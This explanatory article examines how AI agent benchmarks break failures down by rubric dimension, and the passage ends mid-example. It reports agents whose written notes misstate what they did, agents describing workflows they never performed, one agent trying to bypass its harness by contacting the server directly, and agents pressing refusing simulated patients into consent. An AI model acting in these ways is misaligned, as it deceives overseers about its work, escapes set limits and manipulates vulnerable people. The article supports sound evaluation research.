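# Breaking down AI agent failures by rubric dimension: what it shows and what it cannot show

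## Rubrics, criteria and dimensions in agent benchmarks

A breakdown by rubric dimension reports how AI agents fail on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with grading rules. The benchmark's designers write a rubric, or list of yes-or-no criteria, for every task and assign each criterion to a dimension, such as completeness or correctness. After an agent attempts the tasks, they count the failed criteria in each dimension. Developers hope the counts will show what the agent is bad at, which a pass rate alone cannot show. Whether the counts support that reading depends on how the designers wrote, checked and combined the criteria.

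### Agents, runs and tool calls

An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is a function that the surrounding software lets the model use, such as searching a patient's record, placing an order or saving a file. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed format. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps.

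The harness is the software around the model that runs the agent, supplies the tools and records what happens. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that any test of an agent tests the model and harness together. For the same reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the model, prompts, tools and memory among the things evaluators should record for each attempt, so that they can trace a change in results to the change in set-up that caused it.

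A run (many papers say trajectory) is one attempt by an agent at one task, with its full record of messages and tool calls. Language model output varies, so an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The pass rate is the share of runs that pass.

For a task of one step, the pass rate is nearly a full description of how the agent did. Longer tasks are different, and some are now very long: those in the clinical benchmark that Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026) present in *PhysicianBench* take 27 tool calls on average. Suppose that all 27 steps of a task must succeed. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, passes 0.97²⁷ of its runs, or about 44%. An agent that never errs on 26 of the steps but botches the remaining one 56% of the time also passes 44%. One of these agents needs to become more reliable across the board, while the other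 has a single defect that somebody could probably fix in a week. (Real agents repair some of their errors and compound others, so the multiplication is only an illustration.)

Two models can have the same overall pass rate but differ by type of task and in consistency. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, with eight runs per task. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, both had a pass rate of 18.4%. Gemini 3 Pro did better on the legal tasks (23.9% against 20.2%) and Claude Opus 4.5 on the banking tasks (21.6% against 18.8%). Claude Opus 4.5 was also more consistent, passing all eight runs on 8.8% of tasks against 6.5%. Splitting the pass rate by type of task shows some of these differences, but to see what went wrong within a run, an evaluator needs verdicts on the parts of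 that run.

### A sepsis task with five criteria

Those verdicts come from a rubric, the list of criteria for a task. A criterion is a statement about a run that a judge marks as met or not met. The judge may be a program, a language model or a person. In *APEX-Agents*, a task has between one and ten criteria, about four on average.

In an invented task, a man weighing 70 kg arrives at an emergency department with a fever, confusion and very low blood pressure. His record lists a life-threatening allergic reaction to penicillin. The agent is told to start treatment for suspected sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and to write a handover note for the intensive care team. It can search the record, order tests, drugs and fluids, alert staff and write notes. It is also given the hospital's policy, which requires a "code sepsis", an alert that brings a team to the bedside. The rubric has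 five criteria, each under a different dimension, a label that groups criteria of the same kind.

| Dimension | Question behind it | Criterion in the sepsis task |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Is everything the task requires there? | The agent orders a second lactate test after the first comes back high. |
| Correctness | Is the content right, given the facts of the case? | The agent orders at least 2,100 mL of intravenous fluid for the first three hours. |
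| Protocol adherence | Did the agent follow the prescribed procedure? | The agent calls a code sepsis. |
| Temporal sequencing | Did the steps happen in the required order? | Staff draw blood cultures before they give the first antibiotic dose. |
| Safety | Did the agent avoid actions that could gravely harm the patient? | The agent orders no drug of the penicillin class. |

Four of the criteria follow the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines (2026). These favour measuring lactate repeatedly (it builds up in the blood when circulation fails) and giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours (2,100 mL for this patient). They also favour using a code-sepsis protocol and taking blood cultures (samples in which a laboratory tries to grow the microbe), ideally before antibiotics. The allergy criterion comes from the patient's record.

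The five criteria can fail separately. An agent that orders 500 mL of fluid has included fluids but in the wrong amount, so it fails on correctness. Another might treat the patient well but never raise the alert. A third might place every order on the list with the right content but give the antibiotic too early. The safety criterion is unusual because an agent that did nothing would meet it.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, recommend scoring completeness and correctness separately, because an answer can touch every expected point and get many of them wrong. They cite a test by Ruan and colleagues of long expert-level writing, in which models covered over two-thirds of the checklist items on average, but coverage correlated only weakly with accuracy.

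No standard list of dimensions exists. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a computer-parts retailer, gives completeness, correctness, constraint satisfaction (whether the agent applied the business rules) and format compliance as examples. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026), a benchmark for emergency medicine, uses the five dimensions in the sepsis task plus documentation quality.

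### Checking a criterion

Judges check criteria in three main ways, all of which can be applied to the blood-culture criterion. A program can read the log and compare the time of the culture with the time of the first antibiotic dose. A language-model judge receives the criterion and some part of the run's record, then returns a verdict, usually with a short reason. A text match searches the agent's final note for a phrase such as "cultures drawn before antibiotics".

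Now suppose the log has the antibiotic at 10:04 and the cultures at 10:11, but according to the note, the cultures came first. The program marks the criterion as not met, and the text match marks it as met. The language model can catch the contradiction only if it receives the log. Evaluators differ in what they give the model. The judge in *APEX-Agents*, for example, gets the agent's output and a log of the changes the agent made, but not the full run.

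Such gaps between what an agent reports and what it does are common enough to change scores. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in business software, graded four systems in two ways. Their success rates were 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points higher when only the final reply was graded than when the grade also covered the agents' actions and the final state of the data. Dent cites earlier work in which text-pattern checks alone had a false-positive rate of 75%.

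A program that checks only the final state also misses some failures. At the end of the sepsis task, the patient's record contains a culture and an antibiotic regardless of which came first, so only the log or the timestamps show the order. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) documents similar failures in customer-service runs with perfect outcome scores. In 449 cases, Claude sent the user text and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic in its own text when the rules required a calculator tool. These violations did not have to change the final database, so the outcome score did not reflect them.

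Programs can check every criterion in the sepsis rubric, and they seem the best choice wherever they can do the checking. However, Anthropic notes that they are brittle when an agent does something valid in a form the programmer did not expect. Many criteria also leave no trace for a program to check. If the rubric required the handover note to explain clearly what remains to be done, a person or a language model would have to read it. Language models can do this at scale, but their verdicts vary, and evaluators have to calibrate them against human experts.

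### From verdicts to a score

A pass rule turns the verdicts on single criteria into a pass or fail for the whole run. The strictest common rule passes a run only if it meets all criteria. A second rule passes a run if the average, meaning the share of criteria met, reaches some threshold. A third rule, the gated average, does the same but sets the average to zero if the run fails any safety-critical criterion. If s₁ to s₅ are the five sepsis verdicts, with 1 for met and 0 for not met, and s₅ is the safety verdict, the all-criteria rule is the product s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅, the average is (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5, and the gated average is that fraction multiplied by s₅.

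Here are four invented runs of the sepsis task under each rule.

| Run | Criteria not met | All criteria | Average | Average with safety gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | pass | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | temporal sequencing | fail | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | safety | fail | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | completeness, correctness, protocol adherence | fail | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.75, the agent passes three of four runs (75%) under the plain average, two (50%) under the gated average and one (25%) under the all-criteria rule, even though all three rules score the same behaviour. The ranking of the runs also changes. Run C, in which the agent ordered penicillin for a man with a severe penicillin allergy, ties with run B under the plain average but falls below run D once the gate applies.

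Vidgen and colleagues defend the all-criteria rule by arguing that each of their criteria is essential, so a run that misses one has not completed the task. Their highest-scoring agent in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of criteria on average and passed 24.0% of runs. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, applies a similar rule to US hospitals. It counts a sepsis patient as a success only if the patient received every applicable item on a list that includes cultures before antibiotics.

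The all-criteria rule gives the same score to a run that misses one criterion and a run that misses most of them. This is a particular problem in training, where a model learns from differences in score. Mehta and colleagues therefore use the average as the training reward and keep the all-criteria rule for reporting. The average, however, lets trivial successes offset serious failures. Jiang and colleagues describe a clinical test by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the safety-essential ones. Their remedy is a cap on the score that points from other criteria cannot raise. The safety gate is the strictest version of such a cap, so one wrong verdict on a safety-critical criterion gives an otherwise good run a score of zero. The zero also hides how the run did on the other criteria, which readers can learn only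 from the individual verdicts.

### Which criteria failed, what kind they were, and why

Readers of a breakdown tend to merge three questions: which criterion failed, what kind of criterion it was, and why the agent failed it. In run B, the criterion about blood cultures failed, and it was labeled temporal sequencing. A breakdown made after scoring shows both of these facts directly, because the verdicts and labels already contain them. The label is at most a hint about why the agent failed.

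Several different explanations would fit run B's verdicts. The model may never have taken into account that the cultures had to come before the antibiotic. The agent may have ordered the cultures first, at 10:01, treated the reply "order accepted" as confirmation that a nurse had already drawn the blood, and gone on to the antibiotic. Its first request for cultures may have lacked a required field, so that the software rejected it and the agent gave the antibiotic before trying again. Or the agent may have sent both orders together in the right sequence and the harness executed them in the wrong one. A clearer instruction might fix the first of these faults, but it would not fix a bug in the harness.

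The misread reply also shows that a criterion can fail at one step because of an error at another. The antibiotic went in at 10:04 because the agent had misread a message three minutes earlier. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a test of methods for tracing failures, makes this distinction by defining a root step as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that is still unrepaired when the run ends. Later steps that only carry the error forward or reveal it do not count.

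Finding such steps is slow and separate from scoring. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had annotators read 170 failed runs, mark every failure, and identify the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. This took 62.5 hours, or 20 to 24 minutes per run depending on the system. The annotators recorded reasons for failure in different terms from rubric dimensions, such as that the agent misinterpreted a tool's output, invented information, made an invalid call, or lacked information that the user had not given. Any of these could cause a failure of completeness, and most could also cause a failure of correctness.

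The same gap exists in records of human care. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* covers 590 hospital patients, of whom 255 received care that failed the US sepsis bundle. The most common reason, recorded in 79 of the 255 cases, was that the patient had not received 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in time. That count doesn't distinguish cases where a doctor overlooked the low blood pressure from cases where a doctor held back fluid on purpose, for instance because the patient had a weak heart. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign tells clinicians to consider the individual patient when choosing the volume.

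## How failures are assigned to dimensions

Benchmark designers assign failures to dimensions in two ways. They can label every criterion before any agent attempts the task, or have a person or a language model read each failed run afterwards and pick a category for it. The resulting breakdowns look alike in print, but the first counts failed criteria and the second usually counts failed runs. A run that misses three criteria therefore counts three times in the first and usually once in the second.

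### Labels fixed before the run

When a run fails the code-sepsis criterion in the sepsis rubric, the failure counts under protocol adherence, and nobody has to decide at that point what kind of failure it was.

An author can assign labels by judgment or by the form of the rule. A form-based scheme puts every criterion that reads "A before B" under temporal sequencing, whatever A and B are. The two methods can give the same criterion different labels. If hospital policy requires cultures before antibiotics, an author using judgment might reasonably file that criterion under protocol adherence instead. The benchmarks *PhysicianBench* and *Harness-IF* also have labels fixed in advance.

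Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, labelled 17,688 criteria this way. They worked from the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, and wrote reusable templates for six phases of care and five dimensions. The dimensions include decision quality, which covers the clinical judgment or action itself, and evidence grounding, which covers whether the answer uses the key findings. Filling in a template with a patient's details produces a criterion already labelled with its dimension. The study tested language models on written answers, not agents with tools, but the labelling works the same way for both.

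Anyone with the verdicts and the labels can recompute this kind of breakdown. A critic who thinks a criterion is in the wrong dimension can move it and recount every run in seconds. The verdicts also cover runs that passed most of their criteria, so the counts don't depend on someone first choosing which runs to examine closely.

Assigning failures by rubric is limited because a rubric contains only the criteria its author thought of. If an agent repeats the same search until time runs out, the verdicts show unmet criteria, probably labelled completeness, but not that the agent was stuck in a loop.

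### Labels chosen by reading failed runs

In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) sorted 5,886 failed runs after the fact. Their benchmark has 75 tasks from US health administration, 25 in each of three areas. In prior authorization, the agent works for a hospital or doctor's office and asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. In utilization management, it works for the insurer and reviews such requests. In care management, it plays a nurse who contacts a patient, tries to enrol them in a support programme and writes a care plan. The agent uses 87 tools to operate 20 simulated healthcare applications and can consult a handbook of 1,290 documents.

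A run passes only if it meets a set of programmed checks and is also passed by a language-model judge using a rubric. Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of harness and model, with three runs per task, and 864 of the 6,750 runs passed. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, passed 28.0% of its runs. A healthcare worker who attempted 15 of the tasks completed 13.

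The labelling has three steps, and a run drops out as soon as it has a label:

1. A program reads the logs and labels the clear cases, such as a crashed sandbox, a run that hit the time limit or a case that the agent never finalized.
2. For the remaining runs, a second program searches a summary of what went wrong, which Claude Opus 4.7 has written from an extract of the run and the rubric results. Words such as "policy", "section" or "literal" send the run to policy compliance. A description of an agent pressuring a reluctant patient sends it to clinical reasoning, as do most other summaries.
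3. If the summary suggests that the agent made something up, Claude Opus 4.7 rereads the whole run and has to back its decision with exact quotations. It confirmed 48 such cases and moved another 88 to clinical reasoning.

The failed runs came out as follows.

| Category | Prior authorization | Utilization management | Care management | All | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning (had the facts, judged them wrongly) | 463 | 568 | 1,052 | 2,083 | 35.4% |
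| Workflow completion (left out a required step) | 544 | 396 | 433 | 1,373 | 23.3% |
| Abstained or stuck (timed out, looped or refused to act) | 417 | 195 | 309 | 921 | 15.6% |
| Policy compliance (misread the text of a rule) | 362 | 303 | 113 | 778 | 13.2% |
| Tool-use error (malformed or misdirected call) | 147 | 333 | 147 | 627 | 10.7% |
| Harness fault (crash outside the agent's control) | 9 | 36 | 11 | 56 | 1.0% |
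| Hallucination (contradicted or invented the facts) | 10 | 0 | 38 | 48 | 0.8% |
| Total | 1,952 | 1,831 | 2,103 | 5,886 | 100% |

Reading the runs can reveal problems that no rubric author would have anticipated. In one care-management run, where a rubric would have recorded only a missing care plan, Kimi K2.6 left a required prefix off a tool's name. The error messages listed the correct names, but the agent tried to bypass the harness instead, eventually writing its own program to contact the server, and used up its budget.

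Other runs fit more than one category. Grok 4.3, given an insurance request for cataract surgery, wrote a message describing the routing, the nurse's review and the medical director's sign-off without calling a single tool. That is a skipped workflow and also an invented one. The case note in *χ-Bench* says the model "hallucinated the entire workflow as prose", yet the table has no hallucinations in utilization management, so the run must have ended up in another category. With one label per run, one of the two descriptions has to go. (Some evaluators settle such cases with a first-failure rule, which keeps whichever failure comes first in a fixed order.)

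The published labels make these shares easy to recompute, but the labels are harder to reproduce because Claude Opus 4.7 might word a summary differently on a second attempt, and a single word can change the category. The log rules and the word search would give the same results every time on the same inputs.

### Timeouts and reluctant patients

The 1.0% figure for harness fault depends on two decisions about how to classify runs that the software cut short. Chen and colleagues placed runs that hit the 30-minute limit under "abstained or stuck", where they make up nearly half the category. They also reassigned a type of crash specific to DeepAgents, an agent framework that ends the whole run after one malformed tool call. They counted these crashes as tool-use errors because the agent had written the malformed call.

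Both decisions are defensible. The time limit was roughly twice what Claude Opus 4.7 had needed for 99% of its preliminary runs, so most agents that hit it were probably not making progress. The decision on the DeepAgents crashes is less clearly right, because a framework that returned the error message would have let the agent try again. Attributing every tool-use error and half of the stuck runs to the harness would raise its share of failures from 1% to about 19%. That is an upper limit, because some tool-use errors were unrelated to DeepAgents.

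The design of the care-management tasks has a similar effect on the largest category. In 15 of these 25 tasks, the patient starts by refusing to enrol. To pass, the agent must acknowledge the refusal, describe the programme honestly and still get the patient to agree freely. One simulated patient, a 76-year-old with post-traumatic stress disorder, agrees only if the agent meets five conditions, such as first checking that she can talk privately, and avoids seven mistakes, such as implying that enrolment is compulsory. Agents passed 4.4% of the runs in which the patient first refused.

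In 337 runs, the agent rephrased its offer until the patient gave in and consented. Chen and colleagues class these runs as failures of clinical reasoning, along with runs in which the agent behaved ethically but did not persuade the patient, so the label does not distinguish manipulation from ethical behaviour. The correct behaviour is also in some doubt. According to the note on one GPT-5.4 run, the handbook requires the agent to accept the first clear refusal and close the case, but closing the case fails the benchmark's own pass condition.

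Clinical reasoning accounts for 50.0% of care-management failures, a high share that Chen and colleagues attribute to these 15 tasks. Clinical reasoning appears to be the clear leader in the full table, but without care management it would make up 27.3% of the remaining failures, close to the 24.8% for workflow completion.

### Two models in sequence, and several labels per run

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) used one model to read the failed runs and another to label them. Their benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, consists of professional computer work from 55 fields, and they analysed the failures of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on the public tasks. OpenAI's Codex read the logs and scores of each failed run and wrote an "analysis card" on what the agent did right and wrong. It had to cite a file for each claim and separate confirmed errors from guesses. GPT-4o then assigned a category based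 on the card. To limit costs, the researchers told Codex not to read the full transcript, so anything missing from the shorter log was also missing from the card.

Approach was the largest category, with 47% of classified failures, split between wrong strategy (30%) and stopping early (17%). Understanding accounted for 31%, split between gaps in domain knowledge (25%) and invented information (6%). Execution accounted for the remaining 22%, which came from wrong output formats (10%), bugs (8%) and trouble with graphical interfaces (4%). The instructions to GPT-4o list interface trouble under infrastructure, outside the agent's responsibility, but the published breakdown counts it as execution. Sun and colleagues excluded timeouts as limits of the environment, so their breakdown omits stalled runs that would count against the agent in *χ-Bench*.

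Under Sun and colleagues' own definitions, only the understanding failures, 25% of the total, count as failures of domain knowledge. They conclude that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck because they add in approach failures, which brings the share to roughly three quarters. But "approach" is for agents that understood the domain and still chose a bad plan. Even the 25% depends on a generous test, since a failure qualifies if a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, and experts avoid most mistakes.

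A run can also have several labels. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven existing benchmarks with one shared harness. They gave a language model the full record of each failed run, along with any error message and the grader's reasoning. The model could assign each run one or more of six categories: parsing failure, tool invocation error, reasoning deficit, iteration limit exceeded, context overflow and timeout. This avoids the forced choice in the cataract case but changes what the percentages mean, because one run can count toward several categories.

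Suppose an agent fails ten runs. The classifier labels eight with a reasoning deficit and the other two with a parsing failure, and it adds "iteration limit exceeded" to six of the ten. The labels therefore apply to 80%, 20% and 60% of runs, which sum to 160%. Zhu and colleagues normalise the figures to sum to 100% by dividing each count by the total number of labels (16 here), which gives 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. A reasoning deficit present in eight of ten failed runs then appears as half of the total. If the classifier stopped adding the iteration-limit label, the figure for reasoning would rise to 80% with no change in the agent.

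For GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, reasoning deficit received 49.2% of the labels and the iteration limit 32.4%. Every failed run has at least one label, so at least 49.2% of failed runs must have a reasoning deficit. The exact proportion depends on the average number of labels per run. These figures are therefore not comparable with the 35.4% for clinical reasoning in *χ-Bench*, where every failed run has exactly one label.

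The list of categories matters as much as the number of labels. None of the six categories in *UniACE* covers a fault in an outside service. In one run, the agent had to identify the headmaster of a British school, but the school's website refused its requests, and the agent used up its steps on other sources. The obvious label is "iteration limit exceeded", which makes the failure look like the agent's fault.

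### Omission or error

In the sepsis task, an agent that orders no fluids fails the same criterion as one that orders too little. Both count as correctness failures, even though the first is an omission.

Zhang and colleagues deal with this by recording the type of failure separately from the dimension. For three of their five dimensions, including decision quality, the judge marks each criterion as met, error or omission (or, for some criteria, partly met). Decision errors predominated when models had to stage the cancer (48.2%), while omissions were more common in the initial work-up (33.4%) and in follow-up after treatment (30.4%). A plain count of failed decision-quality criteria would not have distinguished choosing the wrong stage from failing to order a scan.

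Another solution is a rule about which dimension an error counts against. *AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions about anaesthesia during surgery. It scores answers from 0 to 2 on clinical correctness, evidence grounding and task completeness, and rates safety separately. A factual error or a misuse of evidence lowers the score for correctness or grounding, and the judge must not count it again as missing content. For example, an agent that recommends the wrong drug for falling blood pressure loses points for correctness but not for completeness, because its plan does include a drug.

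The rule leaves other overlaps in place. For example, a dangerous drug choice is both a decisive defect in clinical correctness and a safety error. Recording it under both dimensions seems sensible, because a dangerous recommendation could otherwise be hidden in an average, but a reader who adds up failures across dimensions will count it twice.

### Misread policy or poor judgment

Chen and colleagues make a finer distinction between policy compliance and clinical reasoning. A failure belongs to policy compliance if the agent misreads the text of a rule, and to clinical reasoning if it reads the rule correctly but applies it wrongly to the patient. Suppose an insurer covers a scan after six weeks of physiotherapy. An agent that takes this to mean six sessions has failed on policy compliance, while one that understands the rule but accepts six weeks of rest as physiotherapy has failed on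 clinical reasoning.

The distinction is clearly defined, but the program applies it by searching for words. A summary such as "the agent cited the right policy section but misjudged the patient's treatment history" describes poor judgment, but the published rule would assign it to policy compliance because it contains "policy" and "section".

One piece of evidence still seems to support the distinction between policy-compliance and clinical-reasoning failures. Chen and colleagues measured the share of relevant handbook policies that the agent opened in each run. The average was 18.5% in policy-compliance failures and 44.0% in clinical-reasoning failures, which would make sense if agents misread rules they had barely looked at but misjudged cases after reading more of the handbook.

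However, most of this gap comes from the mix of tasks. Agents that failed had opened 62.9% of the relevant policies in care management, 21.0% in utilization management and 1.5% in prior authorization, where the answer key cites policies by codes that rarely appear in a run. Half of the clinical-reasoning failures come from care management, and nearly half of the policy-compliance failures come from prior authorization. Weighting the three averages by each category's mix of tasks predicts about 18% for policy compliance and 38% for clinical reasoning, without using any information about what went wrong in the runs.

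### Measuring agreement between labellers

The usual way to find out whether a category is clear is to have two labellers sort the same runs independently. The simplest measure is the percentage on which they agree, but this can be high by luck. If both labellers pass 90% of runs at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

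Chen and colleagues provide a small example. A healthcare worker and the Claude judge each decided whether nine runs had passed.

| | Claude: pass | Claude: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Human: fail | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Claude and the human agreed on eight of nine runs, so pₒ is 0.889. By chance, both would pass a run with probability 6/9 × 7/9 and both would fail it with probability 3/9 × 2/9. These sum to a pₑ of 0.593. Kappa is then (0.889 − 0.593) / (1 − 0.593), or 0.727. With so few runs, kappa would have dropped to 0.53 if the human had failed one more of the runs that Claude passed.

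The two also agreed on 66 of 69 verdicts on single criteria, or nearly 96%. Kappa was only 0.706 because one verdict was so much more common than the other that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. On a larger set of runs, Claude and another model, GLM-5.2, agreed on 88.1% of outcomes, with a kappa of 0.754.

All of these figures are about whether a run or criterion passed. Chen and colleagues report no agreement figure for the seven failure categories. Zhu and colleagues report a kappa of 0.95 between their judge and human labels on 300 runs, and 0.97 between two human annotators, but these figures are also for scoring tasks, not for sorting failures.

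Huang and colleagues compared their automatic judge with anaesthesiologists on each dimension, which is more relevant to a breakdown by dimension. For multi-step decisions, the rank correlation was 0.71 for clinical correctness, 0.68 for completeness and 0.80 for safety. For single decisions, it was lower, at 0.60, 0.59 and 0.51. Jiang and colleagues point out that correlation with experts is not the same as agreement corrected for chance. A judge that always scores one point lower than the expert can have a perfect correlation without ever matching the expert's score. Only one anaesthesiologist rated each answer, so we also cannot tell how often the experts would have agreed with each other.

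To check the failure categories in *χ-Bench*, two people would need to label the same few hundred failed runs independently. Their labels would form a seven-by-seven table, and kappa would be calculated with the usual formula. The most useful cells would be those off the diagonal, which count the disagreements between each pair of categories. If most disagreements were between policy compliance and clinical reasoning, merging the two would lose little, and the merged category would contain 48.6% of the failures.

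## Counting failures by dimension: shares and rates

Once every failed criterion has been assigned to a dimension, evaluators can summarise the failures in two ways. A dimension's failure share is the fraction of all failed criteria that belong to it. Its failure rate is the fraction of its judged criteria that failed. Suppose that agents fail 60 of 600 judged completeness criteria and 30 of 100 judged temporal-sequencing criteria. Completeness then accounts for two thirds of the failures (60 of 90), but agents fail temporal-sequencing criteria three times as often (30% against 10%).

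The two measures are linked. If N_d is the number of judged criteria in dimension d and r_d is its failure rate, the dimension contributes N_d r_d failures. Dividing by the failures in all dimensions gives its share:

share of d = N_d r_d / Σ N_k r_k

Writing N for the total number of judged criteria and r for the overall failure rate, the same formula becomes:

share of d = (N_d / N) × (r_d / r)

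A dimension's share of the failures equals its share of the criteria multiplied by the ratio of its failure rate to the overall failure rate. If every dimension had the same failure rate, the shares would reflect only how many criteria the rubric's writers wrote for each dimension. A dimension can therefore have the most failures just because it has the most criteria.

### Rules that demand and rules that forbid

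In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested how well coding agents follow standing instructions, such as the rules in a project's configuration files. Twelve models attempted 60 coding tasks three times each, with 25 to 35 rules per task. The runs produced 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on single rules, including 8,440 failures.

The researchers grouped the failures by the kind of rule the agent broke. An agent can break a rule that requires an action or sets a minimum only by doing too little, and a rule that forbids an action or sets a maximum only by doing too much.

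| What the rule does | Verdicts | Share of verdicts | Failures | Failure share | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands an action or a minimum | 27,306 | 72.6% | 6,507 | 77.1% | 23.8% |
| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 8,443 | 22.4% | 1,758 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| States a preference | 1,867 | 5.0% | 175 | 2.1% | 9.4% |
| Total | 37,616 | 100% | 8,440 | 100% | 22.4% |

(The two figures of 20.8% in the second row are equal by coincidence.)

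The failure rate was only three percentage points higher for rules that demand something than for rules that forbid something. Rules that demand something produced 3.7 times as many failures, mostly because agents had more chances to fail them. They would still have produced 3.2 times as many if both kinds had failed equally often. The shares alone therefore exaggerate how much more prone agents are to leave things out than to overdo them. Huang and colleagues likewise write that the asymmetry "reflects exposure rather than propensity", where exposure means the number of chances to fail.

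The shares are still useful for deciding where to put effort. The researchers point out that a checker for excess output alone would address about a fifth of the failures. This estimate holds only for agents that face a similar mix of rules, while comparisons of rates depend much less on the mix.

This grouping replaced an earlier one with twelve categories, which the researchers assigned by searching the judge's written reasons for keywords, much as Chen and colleagues did with their run summaries. The researchers dropped the earlier grouping because nobody could reproduce its shares from the released files, and because negation words appear in nearly every reason the judge gives for a failure. It also left 19.2% of failures unclassified.

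*Harness-IF* also sorts its rules into families, which are closer to the dimensions of a clinical rubric.

| Rule family | Verdicts | Failure rate | Failure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output control | 8,000 | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| Workflow | 9,265 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| Code style | 6,342 | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Conditional logic | 5,489 | 19.1% | 12.4% |
| Tool use | 4,352 | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| Quantitative limits | 4,168 | 17.4% | 8.6% |

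Output control has both the largest share of failures and the highest failure rate, so the conclusion that agents do worst on it does not depend on the number of rules. Workflow's share is close to output control's and far above code style's, but mostly because workflow has the most verdicts. If every family had the same number of verdicts, workflow would have 18.6% of the failures and code style 16.1%.

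A failure rate corrects for the number of criteria but not for their difficulty. Agents broke 45.5% of the rules in the user's message, compared with 16.9% of those in tool descriptions. Huang and colleagues warn against comparing these rates because every rule in the user's message went against what models tend to do unprompted, while the other locations had a mix of rules.

### Clinical reasoning in PhysicianBench

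Liu and colleagues built the 100 tasks of *PhysicianBench* from electronic consultations, in which a specialist reads a patient's record and answers a primary care doctor's question. Eleven clinicians reviewed the tasks. The agent works in a record system that holds altered copies of real patients' records and has 14 tools for searching the record, placing orders and saving files.

The tasks have 670 criteria, or checkpoints, in total, and an agent passes a task only if it meets all of that task's criteria. Each checkpoint has one of four labels. Data retrieval covers whether the agent found the facts it needed, and clinical reasoning covers how it interpreted them and what it decided. Action execution covers whether it created the right orders in the system, and documentation covers whether its note is complete and sound.

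Twelve models attempted every task three times. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 46.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 31.7%. GPT-5.5's estimated chance of passing all three runs of a task was only 28.0%. These results are from the first half of 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) has since run 22 models on the same tasks, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. Its index combines *PhysicianBench* with four other benchmarks, and the top ten models on that index had a lower median score on treatment planning than on assessment and diagnosis. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 21.0% of runs on treatment planning and 43.6% on diagnosis.

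Their breakdown by checkpoint label consists of failure shares. Here are five of the twelve models and the average.

| Model | Pass rate | Data retrieval | Clinical reasoning | Action execution | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 10.0% | 42.5% | 19.4% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 10.0% | 50.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 12.4% | 58.3% | 15.3% | 14.0% |
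| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 6.0% | 15.2% | 50.1% | 19.7% | 15.0% |
| Grok-4.20 | 5.3% | 13.6% | 54.4% | 18.7% | 13.4% |
| Average of all 12 | | 12.4% | 50.4% | 18.8% | 18.4% |

Liu and colleagues interpret these figures in two incompatible ways. They call clinical interpretation "the primary bottleneck" in their error analysis and reasoning the "core bottleneck" on their project page. But in their introduction, they write that the failures are spread across retrieval, reasoning and action rather than concentrated in any single bottleneck.

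The paper does not give the number of checkpoints under each label, so the shares cannot show whether reasoning checkpoints fail more often than average. By the formula above, they do only if they make up less than 50.4% of all checkpoints, or fewer than about 338 of the 670.

In a sample task about adrenal insufficiency on the project page of Liu and colleagues, three of the six checkpoints are labelled clinical reasoning and one falls under each of the other three labels. If all tasks had this mix and every kind of checkpoint failed equally often, reasoning would account for 50% of the failures and each of the other labels for 16.7%. The actual averages are close to these figures. One task is weak evidence about the mix in the other 99, but it shows that reasoning could account for half of the failures even if agents failed reasoning checkpoints no more often than the others.

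### Why a model's share can rise as its failures fall

Failure shares must sum to 100%, so when one goes down, another must go up. Documentation makes up 28.1% of GPT-5.5's failures and 22.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Yet Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had fewer failures in every subgroup of every category, including documentation.

To see how both can be true, suppose that Claude Opus 4.6 failed 500 checkpoints and GPT-5.5 failed 350. The totals are invented, but the shares are the published ones.

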